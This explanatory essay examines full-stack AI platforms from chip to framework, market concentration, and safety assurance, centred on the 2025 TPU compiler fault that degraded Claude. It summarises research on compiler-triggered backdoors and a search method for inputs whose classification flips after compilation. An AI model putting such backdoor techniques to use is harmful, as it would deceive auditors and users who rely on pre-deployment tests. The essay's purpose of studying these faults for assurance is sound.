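# Full-stack AI platforms, from chip to framework, and the questions they raise for safety assurance

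## What a full-stack AI platform is and what safety assurance asks of it

A full-stack AI platform is a set of chips, firmware, compilers, libraries and development frameworks for artificial intelligence that one company supplies and controls. Some companies also supply their own models and the service through which people use them. Nvidia is the best-known case. It designs accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks, and writes CUDA, the software most people use to program those chips. Google, Amazon, Huawei, Apple and Tesla have built their own stacks for different markets, each missing different parts.

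More companies are heading the same way. IBM's *The great AI chip rush* lists OpenAI (which developed Jalapeño, its first chip for running models, with Broadcom), Meta and Microsoft among the firms developing their own chips, and reports that Anthropic is exploring the idea. IBM sells AI hardware itself, which may color its enthusiasm, but the motives its engineers give are ordinary. They say that chips are scarce and that a chip designed around one model runs that model more efficiently, and they don't mention safety.

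Safety assurance uses argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe in use. For AI, most of this work tests the model by asking it questions and studying the replies. But users receive the output of a deployed system, which includes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the compiler, libraries, firmware and chip that use them to produce text. The same weights can run on several platforms. Anyone who vouches for the system therefore needs to know something about the layers beneath the model, much of which belongs to other parties.

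### One word, from framework to chip

To choose the next token (a word or a fragment of one), a language model first condenses the text so far into a vector $h$ of a few thousand numbers. Its weights include a row $w_i$ of the same length for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. Multiplying $w_i$ and $h$ entry by entry and adding the products gives that token's score, $z_i = \sum_k w_{ik} h_k$. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and a short sampling program picks one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a vector of 4,000 numbers, computing the scores alone takes 400 million multiplications.

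The weights themselves may give a high score to a false or harmful word, which is the failure most safety testing is meant to find. The developer can inspect the weights, and so can everyone else if the developer publishes them, but the numbers alone are far from enough to explain why one word scores higher than another.

The developer runs the multiplication by writing a line of Python in a framework such as PyTorch, JAX or Huawei's MindSpore. The framework checks that the shapes of the two lists match and passes the operation down. Mistakes at this level tend to be mundane, such as a new version changing a default or a sampling setting making rare words too likely. These frameworks are open source, so an outsider who suspects such a mistake can find it by reading the code.

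The next layer is the compiler, the program that turns the framework's description into instructions for a particular chip. It merges neighbouring operations, arranges data in memory and sometimes changes the format of the numbers. These changes can alter the answer even when nobody has made a mistake, because computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes the order of additions matter. In the standard 16-bit format, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, and adding another 1 gives 2048 again, but adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 2050. Such differences are usually far too small to change the chosen word, but they can change it when two words have nearly equal scores, and every later word depends on that choice.

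An outright compiler fault is worse, because it can produce wrong instructions from correct weights and source code. In 2025, a fault in Google's compiler for its TPU accelerators degraded Anthropic's Claude in this way. Outsiders can see more of this layer on some platforms than on others. Google publishes the core of XLA, the compiler beneath JAX, but supplies the part that produces TPU instructions to customers as a compiled binary.

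On Nvidia hardware, CUDA fills this role. Released in 2007, it includes a way of programming, a compiler and a large collection of libraries. Its basic unit is the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator. In the original style, SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), the programmer writes the steps for one thread and the chip runs thousands of threads side by side, each on its own piece of the data. In our example, one thread might add up part of the sum for one token.

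CUDA 13.1 added another programming style, in which the programmer describes operations on whole blocks of a matrix, or tiles, and the compiler divides the work into threads. According to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Introduces CUDA 13.1 with CUDA Tile* (2025), the two styles coexist, and programmers write tile kernels when they want to use the tensor cores, the chip's circuits for matrix multiplication, and ordinary kernels otherwise. Most developers will write tile code in a Python tool called cuTile. It is built on CUDA Tile IR, an intermediate representation, which is the form a program takes between source code and machine instructions. Only people who write compilers and libraries need to work with this layer directly. Nvidia made it open source in December 2025, according to Dataconomy's *NVIDIA open sources CUDA Tile IR on GitHub* (2025), but Nvidia's closed tools still do the final translation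 into machine instructions.

Most developers call a library kernel for common operations such as matrix multiplication instead of writing their own. Nvidia keeps its main mathematical library, cuBLAS, closed, but publishes CUTLASS, a set of templates for building fast kernels, and NCCL, which moves data between chips. A library kernel can give wrong results for a single matrix size even if it is correct for nearly all others. It can also return slightly different sums depending on how many users' requests the service has batched together, so a tester who sends questions one at a time does not quite test what a busy service delivers.

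The driver then reserves memory on the accelerator and submits the kernel to it. Below the driver, firmware (low-level software that the chip's maker usually supplies and signs) starts and manages the chip. A fault here could expose one customer's data to another, and an attacker who controlled this layer could read or change everything above it. Nvidia publishes the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs in the core of the operating system (a different sense of "kernel"). It recommends these open modules over its older proprietary ones. Accelerators from the Blackwell generation onwards require them, as does Nvidia's confidential computing, the protected mode on which attestation relies.

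Publishing the modules' source is real progress for anyone who wants to inspect the driver, but it covers only part of it. The rest of the driver is the same whichever modules a customer installs, and its source is not in the release. The standard installer also supplies the modules already compiled. Customers can compile them from source instead. Those who don't must either trust that the compiled modules match the published code or rely on a reproducible build, a process that lets anyone compile that code and get exactly the program Nvidia ships.

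Finally, the accelerator multiplies and adds the numbers. A defective chip can return a wrong product without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. A chip could also contain functions that its maker has not documented. Outsiders can run tests and compare answers across chips. Inspecting the circuits, however, takes specialised laboratory work that usually destroys the sample and leaves other chips unexamined. The scores go back up through the driver to the framework, the sampling program picks a token, and the user sees a word.

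### Who owns which layer

The table lists the main platforms as of late 2026. "Open source" here means that the company publishes the code under a licence that lets others use and change it.

| Platform | Layers the company owns | Open source | Closed, or under the company's own licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (CUDA) | Accelerator, firmware, driver, compiler, kernel libraries, some models | CUDA Tile IR, CUTLASS, NCCL, TensorRT-LLM, Linux kernel modules | CUDA toolkit with its main compiler, cuBLAS, rest of the driver, firmware |
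| Google (TPU, XLA, JAX) | Every layer from accelerator to framework, plus the Gemini models and the cloud | JAX, core of XLA | TPU part of the compiler, TPU runtime, firmware, Gemini weights |
| Amazon (Trainium, Neuron) | Accelerator, firmware, driver, compilers, libraries, cloud, some models | Compiler for hand-written kernels, kernel library, kernel driver, links to PyTorch and JAX | Main model compiler and runtime (absent from Amazon's open-source list), firmware |
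| Huawei (Ascend, CANN, MindSpore) | Every layer from accelerator to framework, plus some models and a cloud | MindSpore, AscendNPU IR, Triton-Ascend | Driver, firmware and packaged CANN; some published CANN code has a Huawei licence |
| Apple | Chip, firmware, operating system, machine-learning libraries, devices, some models | MLX framework | Core ML, Metal, compiler for the Neural Engine, most firmware |
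| Tesla | In-car chip, firmware, compiler, driving model, the car | No driving software | The whole driving stack |

The boundaries in the two right-hand columns are less clear than they look in the table. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, describes Neuron, the software for its Trainium chips, as built on an open-source foundation and lists the parts it has opened. These include the compiler for the Neuron Kernel Interface, which engineers use to write kernels by hand. AWS released that compiler under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the separate compiler that translates whole models is not on the list. A reader who saw "open-source compiler" in an announcement could easily misjudge what an outsider can check.

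CANN is the software between the framework and Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei describes it as containing an adapter for frameworks, a library of operators (Huawei's word for kernels and similar routines) and a communication library. In 2025 the company promised to open all of CANN except the compiler and the virtual instruction set, for which it would open only the interfaces, according to The Digital Insider's *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025). By August 2026 it had gone further and released AscendNPU IR, the intermediate representation its BiSheng compiler is built on, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* (2026).

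Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) called the result an open-sourced stack and a full-stack alternative to CUDA. "Full-stack" is more accurate than "open-sourced". Huawei licenses at least some of the published CANN code under its own *CANN Open Software License Agreement Version 2.0* rather than a standard open-source licence. Customers who follow Huawei's *Installing the NPU Driver, Firmware, and CANN* accept an enterprise licence when they download the packages.

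Software licences can limit what an auditor may examine. Where source code is missing, a determined examiner can take the finished program apart, but a licence may forbid this. Nvidia's *End User License Agreement* (2026) covers the CUDA toolkit and the display driver, and an earlier text from Nvidia (2020) forbade users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble any portion of the toolkit. Under terms like those of 2020, an outsider would need both skill and Nvidia's permission to examine the closed parts this way. The complaint that CUDA locks customers in draws on a later clause against translating the toolkit's output for rival chips, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software*.

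### How few suppliers there are

One company's control of many layers would matter less if customers could choose among a dozen such companies. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how much choice they have, using data as of July 2026 and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the standard measure of market concentration in American merger control. The index is $10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is firm $i$'s share of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

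| Step | Largest share | Index | Shares belong to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | firms |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | firms |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | firms |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | firms |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | firms |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | firms |
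| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | countries |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | countries |

Akimitsu's method leans towards caution. It squares only the shares of suppliers named in the source, leaving out small ones, so each score is a lower bound given the underlying figures. Each figure also has a quality label, from "measured" down to "proxy". Some proxies are rough. For example, the score for models uses data from a single service, OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers, and cloud revenue stands in for computing capacity.

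The main finding is that concentration rises from finished models back to raw inputs. The evidence is strong for the steps of making a chip, where the scores rise from design software to lithography and are all measured by firm. The comparison between models and minerals is weaker because the mineral scores are measured by country. When Akimitsu also measures the model layer by country, its score for 2026 is about 5,539 (provisional, from a partial year), close to cobalt mining at 5,562 and above rare-earth mining at 5,054. Refining is still more concentrated than the model layer, but a fair part of the rise from models to mines comes from switching from firms to countries.

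For accelerators, Akimitsu gives only one firm's share, 86 percent. Squaring that share alone would give about 7,400, so the chip layer belongs near the top of the table. The index covers chip-design software but has no entry for frameworks, compilers, kernel libraries or drivers, the layers that translated the word in our example.

One of the paper's arguments still applies to those layers. If an input accounts for a share $\theta$ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in its price raises the product's cost by about $\theta$ percent. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that its price hardly matters, but losing the supply is a danger. Firmware is similar, since customers rarely pay for it separately but the chip does not start without it.

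In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) approach the subject through relationships between organisations. They started from 36 model developers, collected more than 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom. They checked 50 of these relationships by hand and found that 45 were right in every field, four had sources they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status.

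Hardware and computing are the most concentrated part of their map, with an index of 0.054, compared with 0.036 for models and 0.026 for data. The index runs from 0 to 1 and is based on counts of documented relationships, so these scores aren't comparable with Akimitsu's. The hardware score covers 740 companies but is the same as about 18 equally connected companies would produce. Nvidia is the main bridge within that part of the map, with ties to 165 organisations outside its own cluster, followed by AMD with 48.

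The researchers also conclude that concentration is rising over time. That is uncertain, because one of the three measures they cite, the equivalent number of equal companies, is also rising, and by their own explanation a higher value means a more even spread. The map is also biased towards well-publicised deals, English-language documents and firms close to the big model developers. It is good evidence that a few companies are central to the industry, but it cannot show how much any customer depends on a particular compiler, because press releases seldom mention compilers.

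### What assurance asks

Suppose a hospital buys a system that transcribes doctors' dictation. Its assurance case might claim that the transcripts are accurate enough for prescribing. The evidence would include error rates on recordings of the hospital's own staff, and the argument would explain why those tests resemble normal work on the wards. It would also state that the tests ran on the same deployed system that doctors will use. If the vendor later moves the same weights to another accelerator or installs a new compiler, the argument is incomplete until someone repeats the tests or gives a good reason why the change cannot affect accuracy.

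An audit examines a system or company against stated criteria. In an internal audit, the vendor's own staff might check that every compiler update went through the dictation tests before release. In an external audit, an independent party does this checking, but its independence is useful only to the extent that it has access to the evidence. An outside auditor who sees only test logs selected by the vendor can't confirm that every update was tested.

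Accountability concerns who must explain a failure and bear its consequences. If a wrong transcript leads to a wrong dose, the hospital has to answer to the patient, and the vendor to the hospital. The chip maker's accountability depends largely on contracts that most hospitals will never have read. An audit can establish that a faulty kernel dropped a digit without settling who is liable.

Attestation is a chip's signed statement of its identity and the software it is running, which a remote party can check. The hospital could refuse to send recordings to a rented accelerator until it had received such a statement and confirmed that the firmware listed matched an approved version.

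Every check of this kind relies on a root of trust, a component or key that the check takes as given because nothing beneath it can verify it. In the hospital's case this would typically be a secret key inside the chip, which the maker vouches for. If the key leaks, or the maker signs bad firmware, the statement will still look valid. On a full-stack platform, the same company may supply the chip, the key, the firmware and the list of approved versions. A successful check then confirms that the hospital is running the software the company intended, but no signature can show whether that software transcribes drug names correctly.

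### One owner or many

The general argument for integration starts from the difficulty of assigning responsibility in supply chains with many participants. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, describe a "nobody's fault" environment in such chains. The company at the end of the chain blames a supplier's update, the supplier blames the way the company installed it, and neither keeps good enough records to show who is right. Cen and colleagues also note that responsibility and liability fragment when many organisations build a system together, and cite interviews in which engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled.

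Hopkins and colleagues then work through a hypothetical hospital case. A company updates its voice-to-text model, which improves on average but gets worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The errors enter patients' records, which another company's model reads to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its estimates go wrong, and doctors respond too slowly to some high-risk patients. Several hospitals drop the sepsis model, whose maker may not know that the voice-to-text company exists. Hopkins and colleagues ask who, under different forms of ownership, could stop the harm (recourse), correct it (repair), compensate for it (reparation) or keep it from recurring (prevention).

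If one company owns the whole chain, faults are easier to prevent and repair. The company knows every component, can stage its updates and test the components together, and bears the cost of both the failure and the fix. But the hospital has a harder time getting recourse and reparation, because it cannot reject one bad component of a bundle, switching to another bundle is expensive, and the company has little incentive to admit fault. The company can say the hospital set the product up badly, and the hospital has no way to show otherwise. The company may also take a long time to fix a fault that affects only doctors with a few accents, because it fixes faults that affect everyone first.

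The study's open market, in which many small firms compete, has different problems. The hospital can replace the sepsis model, but this doesn't help if the new one uses records from the same voice-to-text model. Compensation through the courts is fairly straightforward if everyone knows who took part and can trace the error, but often they don't know who was involved.

In what the study calls horizontal integration, one company controls all the models while the records platform stays independent. The platform cannot repair a model, but it can see both the models' outputs and what happens to patients afterwards. It could therefore detect a harmful update and press for a fix, provided it has the tools and a reason to use them.

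The study reasons about an invented case and includes no measurements, and the components in that case are models and records rather than compilers and chips. Its logic still applies reasonably well to AI stacks. When the framework, compiler and accelerator come from three different companies, tracing a wrong word in the output requires three engineering teams to share what they know. A company that owns the whole stack can trace the fault from the framework to the circuit with its own staff and source code. For a silent compiler fault this is a large advantage, perhaps the largest safety advantage of integration, and critics of big technology companies tend to overlook it.

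Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, accepts that vertical integration can cut the costs of dealing between firms and produce a coherent service. The paper's objection is to dependence, not to size in itself. A customer that has fitted its data, security procedures and staff skills to one company's products would find it expensive to leave, and researchers without large computing resources may be unable to reproduce or challenge the company's claims about its systems. Marciniak considers the risk greatest where people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to get those decisions reviewed. A full-stack platform can but need not meet all four conditions, and its owner or regulator largely determines whether it meets the last two.

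Breaking up ownership would not by itself answer the objection either, because an independent chip company can keep its firmware just as closed as an integrated one. The more distinctive effect of integration is to remove the party in the middle, the counterpart of the hospital's records platform. A cloud company that runs another firm's accelerators has its own customers to protect, its own engineers investigating wrong answers, and little reason to keep quiet about a fault in someone else's chip. When one company owns the cloud, the compiler and the chip, those engineers still exist and probably find the fault sooner, but they report it to the company that made the chip.

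## The 2025 compiler fault in Google's TPU software that degraded Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. In early August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. These complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones at first, and Anthropic began investigating only late in the month, when they had become frequent and persistent. Its engineers found three separate faults, all in the software used to run the models rather than in the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail. One came from XLA:TPU, the compiler for Google's chips.

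A routing error sent some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. It affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August and 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration of the TPU servers on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. Both problems overlapped with the compiler fault. Anthropic gives no figure for the share of requests that the compiler fault degraded, so outsiders cannot tell how many of that summer's complaints it caused.

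### The workaround and what it hid

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that Claude on TPUs occasionally dropped the most likely next token when the temperature was set to zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of token, and at zero the program should always take the most likely one. The engineers added a workaround for that case.

In August 2025 the engineers traced the problem to a mismatch between two number formats and rewrote the sampling code. The new code went live on 26 August according to the report's detailed account, or 25 August according to its summary. Because the cause seemed to be gone, they removed the workaround.

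The workaround had also masked a fault in the compiler. To save time, the sampling code used an operation called approximate top-k to find the tokens with the highest probabilities. When compiled for the TPU, this operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip handles together).

Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled the change back on 4 September. Complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same fault, so engineers rolled the change back for that model on 12 September. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too as a precaution. By these dates, Haiku 3.5 ran with the fault for nine or ten days, though InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives almost two weeks. The fault did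 not affect customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

Anthropic then switched to exact top-k and moved some related operations to 32-bit numbers. It had originally chosen the approximate version because the exact one was far too slow, but it found during its investigation that most of the speed difference had disappeared. Anthropic had therefore been accepting the risk of an approximation for some time with little benefit in speed.

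### How a program can lose its likeliest word

Claude's probabilities are 16-bit numbers in a format called bf16, which keeps only seven binary digits after the leading 1. A PyTorch tutorial shows that an eighth digit is lost. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring bf16 numbers are therefore 1/512 apart, or about 0.002.

Suppose the model gives "rain" a probability of 0.4012 and "snow" 0.4004. Measured in steps of 1/512, these are

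$$0.4012 \times 512 \approx 205.41, \qquad 0.4004 \times 512 \approx 205.00.$$

Both round to 205 steps, or 205/512, which is about 0.4004, so the two words are tied in 16 bits. "Rain" is still ahead in 32 bits.

The TPU's vector circuits work in 32 bits, so rounding every intermediate result to 16 bits takes extra work. By default, the compiler setting `xla_allow_excess_precision` allows XLA to keep some operations in 32 bits instead. This makes those operations more accurate, but it causes a problem because other operations still use the rounded numbers.

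In a simplified example, one part of the sampling program works in 16 bits and keeps a shortlist of one word. At that precision "snow" and "rain" are tied, so it keeps "snow", which comes first in the vocabulary. Another part works in 32 bits and picks "rain" as the most likely word, but "rain" is not on the shortlist, so the program has lost it. Anthropic's real program sorts probabilities across tens of chips and is far more complicated, but its parts had the same mismatch, and it sometimes dropped the most likely token.

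Anthropic concluded that this first problem was expected behaviour of the setting, not a compiler bug, but developers could reasonably have failed to expect it. OpenXLA, the open-source project behind XLA, publishes a guide to a selection of the compiler's settings. The guide has a heading for correctness but doesn't mention this setting, so a developer who relied on it would not learn that the default can change which word the model ranks first.

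Approximate top-k went wrong in a different way, and no near-tie was necessary. Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, introduced the algorithm for Google's chips. It divides the list into buckets, keeps the best entry in each, and sorts only those. As *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025) explains, the number of buckets determines how many of the true top entries survive on average. If tokens land in $B$ buckets at random, the token ranked $r$ survives when none of the $r-1$ likelier tokens shares its bucket, which has a probability of

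$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{B}\right)^{r-1}.$$

With 1,000 buckets, the algorithm keeps the 40th most likely token about 96 percent of the time. For the most likely token, the exponent is zero, so the probability is 1. Dropping an unlikely token hardly matters, but the compiled program dropped the most likely one, which the algorithm should never do.

Such a fault is also harder to recognise because the operation is allowed to miss some entries. JAX's documentation lists a default recall target of 0.95, meaning that on average the operation may miss one in twenty of the entries it should return. A tester who found an entry missing would have to work out whether the design allowed the loss or a fault caused it.

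### Why the fault was hard to find

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, and tried the change on a small group of users. These steps missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores the final answer can miss a wrong word earlier in the response.

The user reports were also confusing, because each of the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates. One customer might complain while another saw nothing wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August after a routine change to the way Anthropic spread requests across its servers, but the engineers did not immediately connect the two. Privacy rules are worth having, but they slowed the engineers further. The rules limited access to users' conversations, especially those that users had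 not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the answers they needed to explain.

The compiler fault also changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026), by Cano, Saadat and colleagues who work on XLA:TPU at Google, cites Anthropic's report and explains how this can happen. Their compiler merges many operations into one kernel and keeps the intermediate results inside the chip. Engineers can inspect those results by making the compiler write them to memory, but that splits the kernel, changes the instructions and may make the bug disappear.

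One example involves the same default treatment of precision. A program rounds a number $x$ to 16 bits and subtracts the result from $x$ to find the rounding error. In the merged kernel, the compiler skipped the rounding, so the program calculated $x - x$ and got zero for all 131,072 entries. When engineers split the kernel to inspect it, the program stored the intermediate values in 16-bit memory, which rounded them and gave the right answer. Google's team eventually found the fault with a tool that halts the chip and steps through the intact kernel.

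A commenter quoted by InfoQ criticized the apparent absence of unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions) and Anthropic's plan to rely on more evaluations instead. The criticism is fair, but unit tests alone would not have been enough. According to Cano and colleagues, XLA has more than 40,000 unit test definitions, which produce well over a million test executions in one full pass, and silent faults still get through.

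Roune, who led the software for Google's third-generation TPU, considers XLA's tests the most comprehensive of any machine-learning compiler. He says the fault arose because approximate top-k was a new operation with too little testing, although Chern and colleagues had made it available in JAX three years earlier. Roune is also sceptical of safety certification. He once spent about two months overhauling the tests for another AI compiler and exposed a large number of bugs, and he says the certification process he knows would not have led to any of that work. This is one engineer's experience, but it is a reason to be cautious about accepting a certificate as evidence that a compiler is correct.

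Roune also hopes that nobody received bad medical or suicide-prevention advice because of the fault. Such harm is speculative, since Anthropic's report describes degraded quality but records no dangerous answers or injured users. The fault matters for safety assurance because it got past all of Anthropic's usual checks, which included safety evaluations. A compiler fault that only occasionally weakened a model's refusals could plausibly go undetected in the same way, because the weights would be the same ones that had passed the tests.

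### Who could repair it and who would have known

Anthropic could protect its own users without Google's help, by rolling back the change and choosing another operation, but it needed Google to repair the compiler. Its engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the fault, sent it to the XLA:TPU engineers who had developed the algorithm, and worked with them on a fix. Until Google repaired the compiler, other customers who used approximate top-k under the same conditions could encounter the fault.

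The short program returned correct results on an ordinary CPU. This was good evidence that the fault lay in the TPU version, because JAX's source code has a fast version of the operation only for TPUs. On any other device, JAX sorts the list and takes the top entries. Anthropic therefore had a trustworthy result from the same source code to compare with the TPU's.

InfoQ also quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether running on three hardware platforms was worth the effect on development speed and customer experience. Every change needs validation on all three, and the differing symptoms slowed the diagnosis. But when two platforms produce different results, engineers at least know that something is wrong, and a company that can run its model on only one platform can't make that comparison. In this case, a CPU and a few lines of code were enough for the comparison, so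 the reference doesn't have to be another fleet of accelerators. Because JAX is open source, an outside auditor could make the same comparison for a single operation, but would also need Anthropic's weights and sampling code to do so for the whole of Claude.

Users noticed that Claude's answers were worse, but they had no way to discover that a compiler fault was part of the cause. The public knows because Anthropic chose to publish an account of it. The company says it doesn't usually share this much about its infrastructure, but did so because of the scope and complexity of the problems. It mentions no legal duty to report them. Its remedies include more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality tests on the systems that serve real users. The continuous tests matter more for assurance, because they check the deployed system after each change to the layers beneath the model.

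### Comparable faults that came to light in 2026

Google has since found many more faults in the same compiler. Cano and colleagues report over 142 fixed bugs and 103 further findings under review. Most of the fixed bugs were silent numerical errors. AI agents do much of the searching, writing test programs and drafting fixes for human engineers to review. The team also checks for wrong answers whenever Google's automatic tuning system tries faster ways to run real workloads.

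Two of the bugs reached customers. In one case, a compiler update made a customer's evaluation metrics fall by a factor of 100. The daily checks had flagged the fault a few days earlier, but the fix wasn't ready. In the other, a customer's search system silently lost about 30 percent of its top-ranked results. Engineers had already started on that fix and could restore the results quickly. Google's team says it was uniquely placed to test on real workloads because Google develops both the compiler and large AI models. Without that integration, an independent compiler company would have to ask its customers for their programs.

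Open-source software has the same kind of fault, but outsiders can study it. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving language models. About a quarter came from kernels and about a fifth from numerical precision alone. In the worst case it describes, an error in vLLM cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a standard benchmark by nearly 30 percent. The model totaled a sandwich order at $100 instead of $29. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found that vLLM was misusing one of the model's attention mechanisms, which control how much earlier text the model uses. In about half of the 70 cases, developers compared the faulty program with another framework, much as Anthropic compared the TPU with a CPU.

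Such faults can also damage a model during training. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) finds that 57 of 138 high-priority bug reports for PyTorch's compiler involved wrong results produced without raising an error, almost as many as involved crashes. One of these bugs prevented the language model OLMo from training properly.

Anthropic had another quality problem in the spring of 2026, this time in software that runs on top of the model. Users of Claude Code, its programming tool, complained of declining quality for about two months. According to Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company eventually found three faults in the harness, the software that connects the model to the user's files and commands. One of them repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful. Anthropic again published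 an explanation, but Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by its earlier responses and had cancelled their subscriptions.

The closed part of Nvidia's software has compiler bugs too. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, used AI agents to write a program that tests ptxas, the Nvidia compiler that produces the final machine instructions. In three days it found 40 small programs that ptxas translated wrongly, and a week later it had found about 80. Some of these errors probably share a cause, and Lebar does not link any of them to a failure in a real service. He found bugs in AMD's compiler at roughly the same rate, so the closed-source compiler was not obviously worse. AMD had fixed five of its bugs by the time he published, and because its compiler is open source, he could apply those fixes at once or write his own. With ptxas, he could only report the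 bugs to Nvidia and change his test program to avoid them.

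## Experiments on how compilers and chips change a model's output

Many safety tests run a model's weights on whatever hardware and software the tester has. Users may get output from the same weights run through a different compiler, on a different chip and in a much busier service. It seems reasonable to assume that test results carry over if nothing is broken, and since 2025 several research groups have measured how far they do. Their answers depend a good deal on what counts as "the same" output.

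### Same outputs and same decisions

Rounding makes the order of additions matter, as the sum of 2048, 1 and 1 showed, but higher precision reduces the effect. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose sum depends on the order in bf16 but not in 32 bits. The order can still change the last digit of other 32-bit sums.

Compilers rearrange arithmetic for speed. The Columbia-led study *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a tiny model that computes $((0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1)/\sqrt{1}$. The compiler merges the steps into $0.1x + 0.2$. The two formulas are mathematically identical, but a computer can get slightly different answers from them because it rounds at every step.

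The study defines three ways a compiled model can match the original. Let $M(x)$ be the list of scores the original model gives for an input $x$, and $C(x)$ the list from the compiled model. The function $\arg\max$ picks the category with the highest score.

- Semantic equivalence: $M(x) = C(x)$ for every possible input.
- Decision equivalence: $\arg\max M(x) = \arg\max C(x)$ for every possible input.
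- Observable decision equivalence: $\arg\max M(x) = \arg\max C(x)$ for every input in a finite sample.

Semantic equivalence would be ideal for safety assurance, but decision equivalence would usually be enough. Testing alone can establish only observable equivalence, because nobody can try every input.

Chen and colleagues tested three compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and OnnxRuntime) on an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU with three image classifiers. They gave each of the 18 combinations 100 random images from the classifier's test set. The scores differed in all 18 cases, but the decision did not change on any image. The researchers reported that the largest differences were between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-12}$, though the lower figures look too small for 32-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers just above 1 are already about $10^{-7}$ apart.

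If a compiler changed one decision in a hundred, a test on 100 images would miss it about 37 percent of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Later in the same study, Chen and colleagues compared ordinary models with their compiled versions on whole test sets, and the lowest agreement was 99.94 percent, or six changed decisions in 10,000. That is a very good result for most purposes, but it means that decision equivalence was false for some of these models even though the smaller test had found no changed decisions.

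### When a small difference can change a decision

Suppose compilation moves each score by at most $e$. Let the original model's highest score be $s_1$ and its second highest $s_2$. In the worst case the leader loses $e$ and the runner-up gains $e$, so the compiled scores satisfy

$$s_1' - s_2' \ge (s_1 - e) - (s_2 + e) = (s_1 - s_2) - 2e.$$

If the original gap is larger than $2e$, the right-hand side is positive and the leader stays ahead. Any other category started at or below $s_2$, so it can't overtake the leader either. The decision can therefore change only if the top two scores lie within $2e$ of each other. Even then it may not change, because the rounding could widen the gap instead.

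A tester can use this to record the gap for each decision and set aside the ones that rounding could not have changed. But the value of $e$ must hold for every input, and experiments give only the largest difference observed so far. The reasoning also assumes that the compiler works correctly. The TPU fault that degraded Claude could drop the highest-scoring word even when its lead was large, and no allowance for rounding would have covered that.

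Ordinary images rarely give a model's top two classes nearly equal scores, so Chen and colleagues searched for images that do. They took the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and compiled them unmodified with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. Starting from ordinary photographs, they adjusted the pixels step by step to bring the top two scores together and checked whether compilation then changed the classification. When it did, they replaced the least important pixels with random values for as long as the change still occurred in at least 80 percent of cases. The search succeeded for 31 of the 100 models. The models they highlight include a Microsoft classifier with more than 220 million downloads.

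The researchers call these patterns "natural triggers", a name that sounds more sinister than the patterns are. They are large and come from a deliberate search, so a user is unlikely to send one by accident. But the search worked without any mistake in the compiler or tampering with the model, and the other 69 models may still have such inputs even though the search found none. Chen and colleagues also showed that someone can deliberately prepare a model that passes inspection before compilation and misbehaves afterwards.

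### Why language models are more sensitive

An image classifier makes one decision per picture, but a language model makes one for every token, so a change that is rare at any single token is likely to occur somewhere in a long answer.

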